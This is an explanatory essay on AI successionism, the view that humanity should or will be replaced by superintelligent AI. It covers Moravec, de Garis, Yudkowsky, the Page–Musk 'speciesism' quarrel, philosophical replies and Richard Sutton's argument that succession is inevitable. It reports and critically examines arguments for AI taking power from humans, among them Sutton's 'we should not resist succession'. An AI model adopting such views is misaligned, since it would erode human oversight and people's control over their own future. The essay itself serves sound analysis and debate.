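# What AI researchers and the public think about superintelligent AI that might replace humanity

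## What it means to accept being replaced by AI

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms all humans at most or all cognitive tasks. The British mathematician I. J. Good described something like it in the 1960s under the name "ultraintelligent machine", and the leading AI companies are now openly trying to build it. Most of the public argument is about whether people could control such a system and whether it might kill them. There is also a smaller dispute about values. Some AI researchers and technology executives have said they would accept a future in which AI takes humanity's place, and a few have said they would welcome it.

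It is hard to find out how many AI researchers or members of the public hold this view, because people mean different things when they say "AI will succeed us." They may hope for this or dread it, and by "succeed" they may mean that everyone dies or that everyone stops working.

### Superintelligence, succession and replacement

People who write polls and petitions define superintelligence in different ways. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, defines it as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (2026). *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building such systems, sets a lower bar by including AI that is "as good or better than humans across nearly all tasks", so a machine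 that only matched people would qualify. A campaign essay, Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), adds that superintelligent systems would be fully autonomous and able to overpower countries' national security institutions. A person could support funding a superhuman medical researcher that takes orders and still oppose a machine that can defeat an army, so the share of people who say they oppose superintelligence will probably depend on which description the pollster gives them.

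Succession means that AI takes over the leading role in the world from humans, whether or not humans go extinct. Replacement is the narrower case in which AI systems take humanity's place and humans either die out or no longer influence what happens. If AI systems governed but human wishes still shaped what they did, that would be succession without replacement. Successionism is the view that succession is acceptable or desirable. Critics use the word more than adherents do. When the reporter Sigal Samuel attended a symposium on the subject for Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), she found that some participants did not call themselves successionists.

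People don't have to accept being replaced by AI just because it is better than them at things. Chess programs are far stronger than any human player, but people still play chess and run the tournaments. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a November 2026 post that "superintelligence is arriving" and that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (quoted in Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, 2026).

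### Four attitudes behind one answer

Suppose four people work at the same AI company. All four expect superintelligence within their lifetimes and think AI will probably replace humanity afterwards.

Irene expects AI to replace humanity but doesn't want it to. She thinks governments could prevent it with a treaty, and she wants them to act soon. Tomasz wants a human future as much as Irene does, but he thinks competition between companies and countries has made replacement impossible to stop. Grace tolerates the prospect. If humanity ended and something conscious and kind carried on, she would be sorry, but she would not call it a catastrophe. Viktor wants replacement to happen. He believes AI minds could be worth more than human ones, and he would refuse an option to keep humans in charge forever.

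| | Will AI surpass us? | Could people prevent replacement? | Would it be acceptable? | Would you choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irene (expects it) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tomasz (thinks it unstoppable) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Grace (tolerates it) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Viktor (wants it) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a pollster asked the company's staff only "Will AI surpass us?", they would all say yes. A careless journalist could then report that they have accepted the end of humanity, even though half of them are appalled by it.

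Irene and Tomasz disagree about a fact: how much power people still have over the outcome. Grace and Viktor differ from them over values. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning. It finds both kinds of difference in the dispute over whether AI will be humanity's protector or its successor, where speakers hold opposing forecasts and evaluations. Real people also combine these attitudes; Viktor, for example, could believe that nobody can stop the outcome he wants.

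In practice the attitudes tend to go together, perhaps for a psychological reason. Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), argues that thinking about AI risk is painful, and that ideologies that relieve the pain by presenting replacement as "some combination of desirable, heroic, or inevitable" will spread. On this account, someone in Tomasz's position has a motive to move towards Grace's, because an unstoppable event is easier to live with if you believe it isn't so bad.

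*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports that an employee of a large AI lab called permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI "not my preferred outcome". He said he sees no other option once superintelligence exists, and that nobody can now prevent it from existing. He added that AI rule was much better than what he feared most, which was everybody dying. He is mostly a Tomasz. He ranks AI rule above extinction, but that doesn't mean he finds it acceptable, and a report that he "prefers AI rule" would mislead unless it also said that he prefers it to extinction.

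Definitions can cause the same problem. In the autumn of 2026, the word "handoverism" spread through Silicon Valley. Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, explains it as the idea that humanity "will, or should" hand control of its future to AI. Under that definition, Irene is a handoverist because she expects this to happen, even though she dreads it. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, keeps only the "should", which excludes Irene.

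### What might happen to the humans

It also matters what people imagine when they say that they would accept it. At least four different outcomes turn up in the literature.

The worst form of replacement is violent extinction, in which AI systems kill everyone or take the resources that people need to live. People can accept replacement without accepting this. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that some successionists explicitly oppose human torment and destruction but are open to a future in which digital species replace humanity as we know it.

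Such people may be imagining a gradual and voluntary dying out, with no killing. People would live long and comfortable lives, have few children or none, and come to regard AI systems as heirs in whom something of humanity continues. A researcher at a major AI company gave Samuel a version of this view, saying that it was okay if humans did not survive, because AI systems had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. He clearly accepted human extinction, but did not say how it would happen.

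Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, describes a slow decline that nobody chooses in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay on OpenAI's website that gives his own views. He imagines a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, allocate the capital and run the factories better than people can. Human involvement only slows the company down, so its owners have a strong incentive to hand over control. If this happens across the economy, markets may come to serve the demands of machines at least as much as those of people. Each owner makes a voluntary and sensible decision, there is no violence, and humanity still loses what Ball calls its primacy. He leaves open whether people would then prosper or become irrelevant. He doesn't endorse any of this. *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI* (2026), in The Harvard Salient, reports that he argued in the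 original lecture for keeping humans in charge.

A third possibility is merger with machines. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2017 that humans could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence or work out what a successful merge looks like. (A bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer and then has no further role.) His idea of a merge ranged from close friendship with a chatbot, through electrodes in the brain, to uploading human minds into computers. Altman presented this as the way for humanity to survive. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* (2026) treats the same proposal as human extinction, since no biological humans would be left. The two sides could agree on every physical detail and still disagree about whether anyone survived, because that depends on whether an uploaded mind is still human. In May 2026, however,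 Altman wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people" rather than entities that replace them, according to The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (2026).

Two older movements disagree about whether humanity should continue. Transhumanists think people should use technology to enhance their own bodies and minds, so that some version of humanity carries on. Posthumanists, in the sense relevant here, think humanity should give rise to descendants that leave it behind altogether.

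The last outcome is coexistence under AI leadership, in which people survive and AI systems make the important decisions. In *Against Against Handover*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) defends some forms of this and distinguishes it from what he calls true successionism, the view that AIs should take over by killing humans or forcibly overriding their interests. What he calls a handoverist puts human interests first and thinks that aligned AIs (systems whose goals match what people want) might serve those interests best if they were in control. He argues that government is a service, and that people are generally glad to automate a service when a machine does it better. His division leaves out people who would let humanity die out peacefully for the sake of better minds, because they don't put human interests first but also don't want AIs to kill people or forcibly override their interests.

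Alexander's proposals also differ so much that someone could easily support the weakest and be horrified by the strongest. In the weakest, military AIs are loyal to democracy, so that no president could use them to stage a coup. A stronger one lets an AI run for president. In another, each citizen trains an AI delegate on their political views and can overrule it at any time. The strongest, as Teslo describes it, is a godlike AI that arranges the world as it sees fit.

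Whether that last world counts as replacement depends on whether humans still "matter" if the AI cares about their welfare but they cannot change its mind. Alexander is content with that arrangement if the AI really is benevolent. Teslo wants humans to be able to change the AI's mind, and objects that it is hard to see what role democracy, or the consent of most of humanity, would have.

Handing over government is also a much bigger step than handing over work. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made this point in late 2026 after the news site Axios reported that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. He called turning over governance to AI a terrible idea and said people were confusing it with letting AI drive a car or design a cancer drug. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the reply in full in *Being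 Against Handoverism* (2026).

### What a statement, an impression and a survey can show

A signed statement or an interview gives one person's reasons. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, has publicly argued for accepting AI successors, and anyone can check his reasoning and reply to it. His example shows that a prominent researcher can hold this view, but not how many of his colleagues agree. Readers may also doubt that a public statement is sincere. Williams, for example, wrote in a headline that he did not believe Amodei.

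Reporters and insiders have given conflicting general impressions of what people around them think. Samuel wrote in May 2026 that successionism "is not a fringe view". Teslo wrote in November, three weeks after moving to San Francisco, that it "doesn't seem like a popular or common position". Both may have accurately described what they saw. Samuel was at an invitation-only meeting about building a "worthy successor" to humanity, and its organiser told one speaker that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with his view that AI should remain a tool. Samuel could name only the keynote speakers, so nobody can ask the researcher who was at ease with human extinction what he meant.

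Williams cites an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. This is one observer's guess, not a survey result, and it concerns handing over control, which people can support without accepting extinction. Other accounts suggest that even someone who has worked in the field for years could undercount the people who hold these views. Roman Yampolskiy, in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), claims that most AI researchers do not realise that colleagues who favour replacement exist, and Ball says that the consensus he describes is mostly left unsaid.

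Measuring how common an attitude is requires a survey, preferably of a representative sample. To get one, pollsters draw respondents at random from a population, or weight the answers so that the group matches the population in age, sex, education and so on. For a simple random sample of $n$ people, if a share $p$ give some answer, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. When answers split evenly, that is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 people and nearly 10 for 100. This margin doesn't apply to a self-selected sample, such as readers who click on a website poll, and the results describe only the people who took part.

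The formula also does not account for people who decline to answer. Suppose 150 of 1,000 invited AI researchers reply to a survey, and 15 of them say they would welcome replacement. That is 10% of the replies, but the true share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 1.5%, if none of the other 850 agree, to 86.5%, if all of them do. Neither extreme is plausible, but the 10% estimate relies on the assumption that those who replied resemble those who didn't, and people with strong feelings about AI may be more likely to reply.

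The wording of the questions also limits what some surveys can show about accepting replacement. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an expert survey from 2012 and 2013, asked when superintelligence would arrive and how it would turn out. The experts gave a 31% probability that the result would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. This forecast does not show whether any of them would have minded being replaced by something they judged to be better. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a Swedish questionnaire for the general public, asks whether AI development will lead to "superintelligent machines that become impossible for humans to control" and, if so, when. Neither question covers whether people would accept being replaced, so Irene, Tomasz, Grace and Viktor could all give the same answers.

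## Early statements, and the quarrel between Larry Page and Elon Musk over speciesism

Some researchers argued for replacing humanity with AI decades before any company set out to build superintelligence. The best-known early case is *Mind Children* (1988), by Hans Moravec, who directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec foresees, and welcomes, a future in which cultural change has "swept away" humanity and its artificial offspring have taken over.

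### Why Moravec called the machines our children

Moravec argued that people inherit both DNA and culture, by which he meant all the information they keep outside their genes, in brains, libraries and computers. Genes usually outlive the person who carries them, because relatives have copies, but much of what a person has learned dies with them. Culture still needs human bodies to survive, but machines do more of this work every year, and Moravec expected them eventually to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. Culture would then pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, leaving human DNA "out of a job".

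So the machines would be descendants because they inherit human culture, though not human genes. Moravec later wrote in *Robot* that they would also share human goals and values, according to the synopsis on the bookseller Blackwell's website. He needs this addition because a machine could learn everything humans know and still pursue goals that no human would care about. Most parents are happy for their children to outlive and outdo them, but few people would think of such a machine as their child, even if it had inherited human culture in Moravec's sense.

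Moravec also thought that individual people could join the machines. *No Loyalty to DNA* (Leithauser, 1989), a New Yorker review of the book, quotes his description of how this would work. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient and works through the brain one layer at a time. For each layer, it writes a program that reproduces the tissue's signals, and the patient presses a button to switch between the tissue and the simulation. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the switch permanent and removes the tissue. By the end, the skull is empty and, Moravec says, the mind is running on a computer.

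Leithauser complained that Moravec assumed a mind is a kind of machine without arguing for it. Moravec introduces "pleasure" and "pain" as labels for two kinds of message in a robot's software, then drops the quotation marks and writes as if robots felt them. If he is wrong about this, machines in the future he describes could carry on human culture without anyone experiencing it. Leithauser also suspected that a person who could not die would no longer be human, so humanity might cause its own extinction by becoming immortal.

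According to a LibraryThing description of the book, Moravec expected machines to match humans within forty years, or by about 2028. Ten years later, Moravec (1998) judged that his near-term forecasts had held up pretty well, except that household robots had not arrived. He now expected thousand-dollar computers to reach humanlike competence in another forty years.

In a 1989 article quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Moravec wrote that he "cheerfully concludes" that humanity is living through its last century, and he suggested ways to speed up humanity's exit. He clearly fits the description of Viktor, the imaginary employee who wants AI to replace humanity and would choose that outcome.

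### De Garis's war and Yudkowsky's change of mind

Hugo de Garis, a researcher who tried to build artificial brains in hardware, wanted much the same thing as Moravec but expected other people to fight it. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he forecasts that humanity will split over whether to build "artilects", machines with godlike intelligence. The Cosmists, as he calls them, want to build artilects and think that holding back such minds would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale. The Terrans refuse to run any risk that artilects will exterminate humanity, so they attack the Cosmists before the machines are ready. De Garis sided with the Cosmists, even though he expected this war to come late in the twenty-first century and, with the weapons of that time, to kill billions of people. In his forecast, the disagreement over values causes these deaths whether or not the artilects would have been kind.

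Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known opponents of building superintelligence, once put the Singularity (the point at which smarter-than-human minds transform the world) ahead of humanity. He held this view in 1998, as a teenager, and explained it ten years later in a series of autobiographical essays. He had believed that there was a correct answer about what is worth doing and that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover it and act on it. If a superintelligence replaced humanity, he reasoned, that would therefore be the right thing to do.

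Yudkowsky gave up this belief in the early 2000s. He came to think that an extremely intelligent machine could still pursue a worthless goal, and so could destroy humanity and put nothing of value in its place. His loyalties needn't have changed much for him to reach this view, since when he was younger he was willing to give up humanity for something better, and he now doubts that we would get it. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

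### What Page said to Musk

The most famous exchange about AI replacing humanity took place between Larry Page and Elon Musk at Musk's birthday party in the Napa Valley. Page co-founded Google and was running it when it bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014. He and Musk were friends, and Musk often stayed at his house in Palo Alto, where they argued about AI late into the night, according to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), by Musk's biographer. At the party, Musk warned that AI systems might make humans irrelevant or extinct. Page was unworried and called him a "specist", someone biased in favour of his own species. "Well, yes, I am pro-human," Musk replied.

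Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, published an account before Isaacson did. He heard Page and Musk argue and described the scene in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Metz, Weise and colleagues spoke to two of the party's guests for *Ego, fear and money* (2023), a New York Times investigation. Musk has also told the story several times, most recently under oath in April 2026 during his lawsuit against OpenAI, as reported in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*.

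The accounts agree that Page accused Musk of speciesism, though they spell the word in several ways. They differ over what Page was defending, and each version of his view comes closest to a different attitude:

| Account | Page's view, as reported | Nearest attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution | Viktor, who wants replacement |
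| Isaacson | Machines surpassing humans would just be the next stage of evolution, and machine consciousness would be as valuable as ours | Grace, who tolerates it |
| Metz and colleagues | Humans will merge with machines, many kinds of intelligence will compete, and the best will win | Unclear |
| Musk's testimony, in Dawn | If AI wiped out all humans, that would be fine so long as AI survived | Grace, in an extreme form |

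The accounts also disagree about the date. Isaacson puts the party in 2013. Metz and colleagues put it in July 2015, when Musk celebrated his 44th birthday, and Rivlin (2025), in a book on the AI industry, also dates the argument to that summer. Musk has given both dates. He gives 2013 in *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), from the lawsuit he filed that year, but Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that he spoke in court of a 2015 meeting. A Wall Street Journal essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, dates the conversation described in Tegmark's book to 2017, probably by mistake, since the book came out that year.

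The complaint probably doesn't independently confirm Isaacson's date. Musk's lawyers filed it five months after Isaacson's book appeared, and they seem to have copied his account, since they describe the exchange in almost the same words, down to a misplaced hyphen in "artificial intelligence-systems". Musk and Page argued about AI so often that Page may have made the accusation more than once, or witnesses may have merged several evenings into one.

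Page appears never to have given his version in public. He had not commented on Musk's testimony when Financiarul's *Dezvaluirea care zguduie Silicon Valley*, a Romanian news report, covered it. There is good evidence that Page defended digital life against Musk's objections, because Tegmark heard him do so and published his account years before Musk filed any lawsuit. The evidence is thin for the much more damaging claim that Page would be fine with the death of every human, which rests on Musk's memory of a private argument more than ten years earlier.

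### Did the quarrel lead to OpenAI?

According to Roytburg, Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because Page called him a "specieist". Whether this could be true depends partly on when Page said it.

If the quarrel took place in 2013, it came before Google bought DeepMind and helps to explain what Musk did next. Isaacson describes how Musk and his friend Luke Nosek tried to raise money to block the deal, and spent an hour on a call with DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis from an upstairs closet at a party. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," Musk told Hassabis. Page later set up a safety council with Musk as a member, but it met only once. Musk went on to host dinners about how to counter Google, lobbied President Obama for regulation in May 2015, and then founded OpenAI with Sam Altman, on this timeline about two years after the quarrel.

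If the quarrel took place in July 2015, it came only months before OpenAI was incorporated that December, which fits Musk's claim better. But a quarrel that late can't be why he fought the DeepMind deal, so he must already have distrusted Page with AI.

The evidence is solid that OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that documents the parties submitted before the trial show Musk and Altman agreeing in 2015 to develop AI more safely than the profit-driven companies run by Page and others. The evidence that one insult led to OpenAI's founding is weaker. Hassabis had warned Musk about superintelligence in 2012, and Musk responded by investing $5 million in DeepMind to keep an eye on it, so he was worried before either possible date of the quarrel. Altman also had his own reasons. Musk's complaint quotes Altman as writing in 2015 that superhuman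 machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and says Altman approached Musk with the idea for a lab.

Musk also had an interest in the court seeing OpenAI's original mission as noble, because he was seeking more than $150 billion on the grounds that OpenAI had betrayed it. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk had lost a power struggle and was nursing "sour grapes". In May 2026 the jury rejected his claims because he had filed them too late. According to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), it did not rule on their merits, so the verdict doesn't settle whose account of the founding is right.

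People often say that the insult ended the friendship. Musk called it "the final straw" in a 2023 television interview, quoted in *Google co-founder Larry Page once called Elon Musk a 'specist'* (D'Cruze, 2023). In court, however, he said that Page refused to speak to him again after Musk hired the researcher Ilya Sutskever away from Google for OpenAI. Both accounts could be true if Musk minded the insult more and Page minded losing Sutskever more. They were still not speaking in November 2026, according to *Larry Page Reportedly Gave This Two-Word Prediction About the Future of AI* (Small, 2026).

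### Altman's merge and Thiel's pause

In his 2017 essay on merging with machines, the source of his "biological bootloader" remark, Altman says superhuman AI is coming unless humanity destroys itself first. He argues that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, and he recommends merging as the best way for humans to avoid losing. He therefore thinks people can still prevent replacement and should, unlike Tomasz, who believes it is unstoppable. His view is closest to that of Irene, who expects replacement and wants to stop it, although she would use a treaty and he would use brain implants.

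Musk has a similar plan. He told the court that his brain-chip company, Neuralink, aims to make AI safe through "AI-human symbiosis". Truthdig's essay argues that this makes him an odd champion for humanity, because he too expects some kind of posthuman being to run the world and disagrees with Page mainly about which kind.

The investor Peter Thiel was much less definite. In June 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether he would prefer the human race to endure, and Fortune (2025) reported that he struggled to answer. The pause became famous, but people who retell the story tend to leave out that Thiel said yes when Douthat asked again whether the human race should survive. He then talked about transhumanism and his wish for people to transform their bodies far more radically than medicine now allows. His hesitation is compatible with Grace's attitude, but he may simply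 have been unsure whether such transformed people would still count as the human race, so the pause is poor evidence for any of the four attitudes.

### Is it a prejudice to favour humans?

The accusation of speciesism deserves an answer, whatever Page said at the party. The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Both were writing about animals. Singer compares speciesism to racism. A racist gives less weight to someone's suffering because of their race, although race makes no difference to how much a burn hurts. Singer thinks species is equally irrelevant, so if a pig and a person feel the same amount of pain, it is prejudice to count the pig's pain for less because it's a pig.

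People who disagree often point to abilities that humans have and pigs lack, such as language or reason. Singer replies that newborn babies and people with severe brain damage may lack these too, and nobody thinks their pain matters less. So someone who puts every human above every animal must be judging by species alone.

Page applied the same reasoning to machines. In Tegmark's account he accused Musk of treating life forms as inferior just because they were made of silicon. His argument might run like this:

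1. If we give two beings' interests different weight, there must be a morally relevant difference between them.
2. Being human, or being made of carbon, is not morally relevant in itself.
3. An AI could have everything that is morally relevant, such as consciousness and interests of its own.
4. So giving that AI's interests less weight because it isn't human is a prejudice.

This is a reasonable argument for treating a conscious AI well, but it doesn't show that people should accept being replaced by one. If the AI's interests count as much as ours, it has no more right to kill us for our resources than we have to kill it. To justify replacement, Page would need a further premise, such as that a future full of better minds would have more total value. Singer's reasoning also counts against the idea that many kinds of intelligence should compete and the best should win, because he denies that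 being cleverer entitles anyone to ignore the interests of others.

The third premise may also fail for the AI systems that people actually build. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander contrasts two futures. In one, AIs like the friendly robots of science fiction spread through the galaxy, squabble over politics, make strange art and remember humans fondly. In the other, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He can imagine siding with Page in the first case and Musk in the second. He wants to know whether the AIs would be conscious, exist as separate individuals, and care about art and philosophy. Someone who opposes replacement because the AIs might lack these traits isn't a speciesist, because they would be just as unhappy about humans evolving into unconscious paperclip makers.

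The harder case is an AI that passes all these tests. Several writers have argued that people may still prefer humans to it.

The philosopher Bernard Williams denies that preferring humans resembles racism. In "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death, he points out that racists seldom give a person's race as their whole reason for treating them badly. They claim, falsely, that people of that race are stupid or dishonest. But people openly give "she's a human being" as a reason to rescue a stranger, and everybody understands it without further justification. Williams also rejects the demand that humans justify their preference from a neutral point of view, because he thinks no such point of view exists. He argues that people can put humans first because humans matter to them, without claiming that humans matter most in the cosmos.

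A defender of Singer could answer that some societies have accepted "he's one of us" as a complete reason for racial favouritism, and that everyone there understood it. People can understand a reason even if it isn't a good one. Williams's second point is stronger, but if there is no neutral point of view, a conscious AI that puts AIs first isn't making a mistake either.

Williams tests his view with a story about aliens who are wiser and fairer than us, take charge of the Earth, and conclude that the planet would be better off without humans. Some people might agree to go because they are anxious not to be prejudiced. Williams thinks we should ask them which side they are on.

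Alexander imagines much nastier aliens, whose fleet scientists detect on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than us and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams of their own. Humans might still beat them with a clever trick, such as a microbe or a computer virus, and Alexander bets that even Page would say we should use it. He compares the humans to Native Americans who didn't want English colonists to wipe them out, and says it would be very strange to call that preference racist. He argues that everyone has basic rights to life, liberty and property, and that aliens who violate them are less superior than they think.

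But this explanation has little to do with being human. If the fleet were full of humans from another planet, the people on Earth would have the same right to defend themselves. The example shows that replacement by force is wrong, but not that it's permissible to prefer one's own species. It also gives no reason to oppose a peaceful replacement, in which humans have fewer and fewer children until none are left. Alexander accepts this, and writes that he would be most willing to be replaced by AIs that didn't want to do it by force.

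Nina Panickssery, an AI safety researcher, gives a reply that also covers the peaceful case, appealing to love of one's own kind. Parents love their children without first judging them better than all other children. If a stranger offered to swap a couple's daughter for a cleverer and happier girl, they would refuse, and nobody would accuse them of bias. In the same way, people can want humans to continue because they love humans, even if they admit that the machines would be wiser and happier.

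An obvious objection is that a racist could also claim to act out of love for his own kind. Racial favouritism takes jobs, homes and safety from people who already exist and have a claim to them, but deciding not to build AI successors takes nothing from anyone, because the successors don't exist. This defence no longer holds once conscious AIs are running and have interests of their own. A human who then wanted to delete them out of love for humanity would look much more like the racist.

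Love of one's own kind may entitle people to defend humanity and to prefer it, but it also doesn't show that humans matter more than AIs. If two children are drowning and one of them is yours, you may save yours first. That doesn't make your child worth more than the other one, whose father may save his own first for the same reason. Suppose that an alien with no ties to either side finds humans and equally conscious AIs in danger and can save only one group. Panickssery's argument gives the alien no reason to choose the humans.

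## Richard Sutton's argument for accepting AI successors

Richard Sutton is probably the most eminent AI researcher to argue in public that humanity should accept AI successors. A professor at the University of Alberta in Canada, he helped to found reinforcement learning. In this method, a programmer gives a computer program a reward to pursue, such as winning a game, and the program finds out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In March 2025 he and his long-time collaborator Andrew Barto won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, according to Amii's *Rich Sutton, A.M. Turing Award Winner*. (Amii is the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, where Sutton is chief scientific adviser.)

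Sutton doesn't expect today's chatbots to become our successors. He considers large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, a "dead end" for superintelligence, according to *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), The Tech's report on his MIT lecture. He wants to build agents that start with as little human knowledge as possible and keep learning from their own experience for as long as they run.

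### His statements from 2015 to 2026

In a 2015 talk, Sutton asked whether, if "everything fails" and AI kills us all, it would be "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life." The journalist Garrison Lovely quoted this at the start of his Jacobin article *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) and again in an Obsolete post about the article, *My Cover Story in Jacobin*.

Sutton's *Creating Human-level AI*, a set of slides from around the same time, is much milder. The slides must predate AlphaGo's 2016 victory over a Go grandmaster, because Sutton projects that a computer will become world Go champion in 2025. He gives human-level AI about a 90% chance of arriving eventually and a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. He warns against enslaving AI systems and wants laws and institutions that let humans and AIs share power, though he says that "conventional humans" will inevitably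 be less important. Under this plan, humans would coexist with AIs that lead, and nobody would have to die. Lovely's quotation isn't on the slides. If it comes from the same talk, the "everything" that fails may be this plan for sharing power, and Sutton may have meant the quotation as a consolation rather than a goal.

In 2022 Sutton urged researchers to understand intelligence well enough to "create (or become)" beings of greater intelligence, according to Amii's *Richard Sutton's AI Week Keynote* (2022). The words "or become" allow for humans to be the successors.

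Sutton was bluntest in 2023, when he said in a July talk that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". At a conference in Toronto the same year, he argued that some AI systems might be more like citizens than tools, and that treating powerful ones as slaves would be unethical. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars. He also told Lovely, for the Jacobin article *Can Humanity Survive AI*, "Biological extinction, that's not the point." He thought that "the light of humanity", including our understanding and consciousness, could go on "without meat humans".

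In August 2024, Sutton was a guest on The Trajectory, a podcast on which Daniel Faggella asks researchers what a worthy successor to humanity would be like. The episode, *Richard Sutton*, is subtitled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place".

The Turing Award brought him larger audiences. Soon after winning it, he said that people who warn of AI doom were "out of line". In May 2025, he told a conference in Edmonton that part of humanity's role in the universe is to create intelligent machines. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* reports both remarks. In June, he told an audience at the National University of Singapore that AI would be an "unalloyed good" for the world, according to NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). He gave the fullest version of his argument that September in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh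 Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025).

In 2026 Sutton has talked more about engineering. His MIT lecture in May and a talk in Shanghai in July were mostly about how to build agents that learn from experience, judging by The Tech and a Chinese news report, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026). In Shanghai he guessed that artificial general intelligence might be 5, 10 or even 20 years away. That month he also launched a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. It hopes to build an agent that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, investors at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital asked him whether humans would become irrelevant if everything went right at Oak. He replied, "I don't think that's true at all," and added that the world would become more exciting and interesting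 for humans.

That sounds very different from "we should not resist succession", but Sutton doesn't seem to have retracted anything. The abstract of his February lecture in Los Angeles, *The future of AI* (2026), still presents AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe. He has believed since the 2015 slides that nobody can stop AI and that people should share power with it instead of trying to control it. He has changed how he talks about humans dying out. He brought the subject up himself in 2015 and 2023, but in 2025 and 2026 he has mostly discussed it when an interviewer asked. He may have become more hopeful, or wanted to reassure possible investors. Either way, his statements are compatible, since humans could become less important, as his slides predict, without becoming irrelevant.

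### The four steps

Sutton told Patel that succession is inevitable, for these reasons:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

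Sutton concludes that power will pass either to AI or to humans who have augmented themselves with it. He presented the same steps two weeks earlier as the "tenets" of realistic forecasting, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

The premise about authority is true, but governments don't have to agree about how to run the world in order to ban one technology. Countries hostile to each other agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Sutton's reply, in his slides, is that AI has "too much value" and "too many independent actors" are working on it. Industry found affordable substitutes for the ozone chemicals, but a country that gave up superintelligence might fall behind any rival that cheated. So Sutton gives good reasons to think that prevention would be hard, but not that it would be impossible. According to Rifat, the Toronto panel agreed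 that technological progress can look inevitable even when individual decisions matter.

The claim that researchers will understand intelligence is plausible in the long run. If people are biological machines, as Sutton thinks, scientists can in principle work out how they function, but it could take a very long time. Sutton said at MIT that he couldn't yet show large-scale examples of the design he proposes, because it needs reliable continual learning, which nobody has achieved.

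His argument may not need this step, because companies can build things they don't understand. Sutton complains that large language models are "so uncontrolled, so unknown" that they are a poor way to do science. He also thinks they are a dead end, but if he is wrong, superintelligence could arrive before anyone knows how intelligence works.

AI progress is unlikely to stop exactly at the human level. Evolution had to build brains out of cells, and Sutton points out in his slides that engineers can use other materials and try out designs much faster. Chess and Go programs surpassed the best human players and kept improving. But researchers could decide to stop, or governments could make them, so this step of the argument depends on the claim that nobody has the authority to prevent further progress.

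The claim about power fits the history of humans and other apes, but human society less well, because the smartest people in a country seldom run it. Sutton uses the computer scientist John McCarthy's broader definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Money and power help with almost any goal, so a being that is very good at achieving its goals will probably acquire both. But if an AI's goal is to do what people tell it, then the more intelligent it is, the more power those people have.

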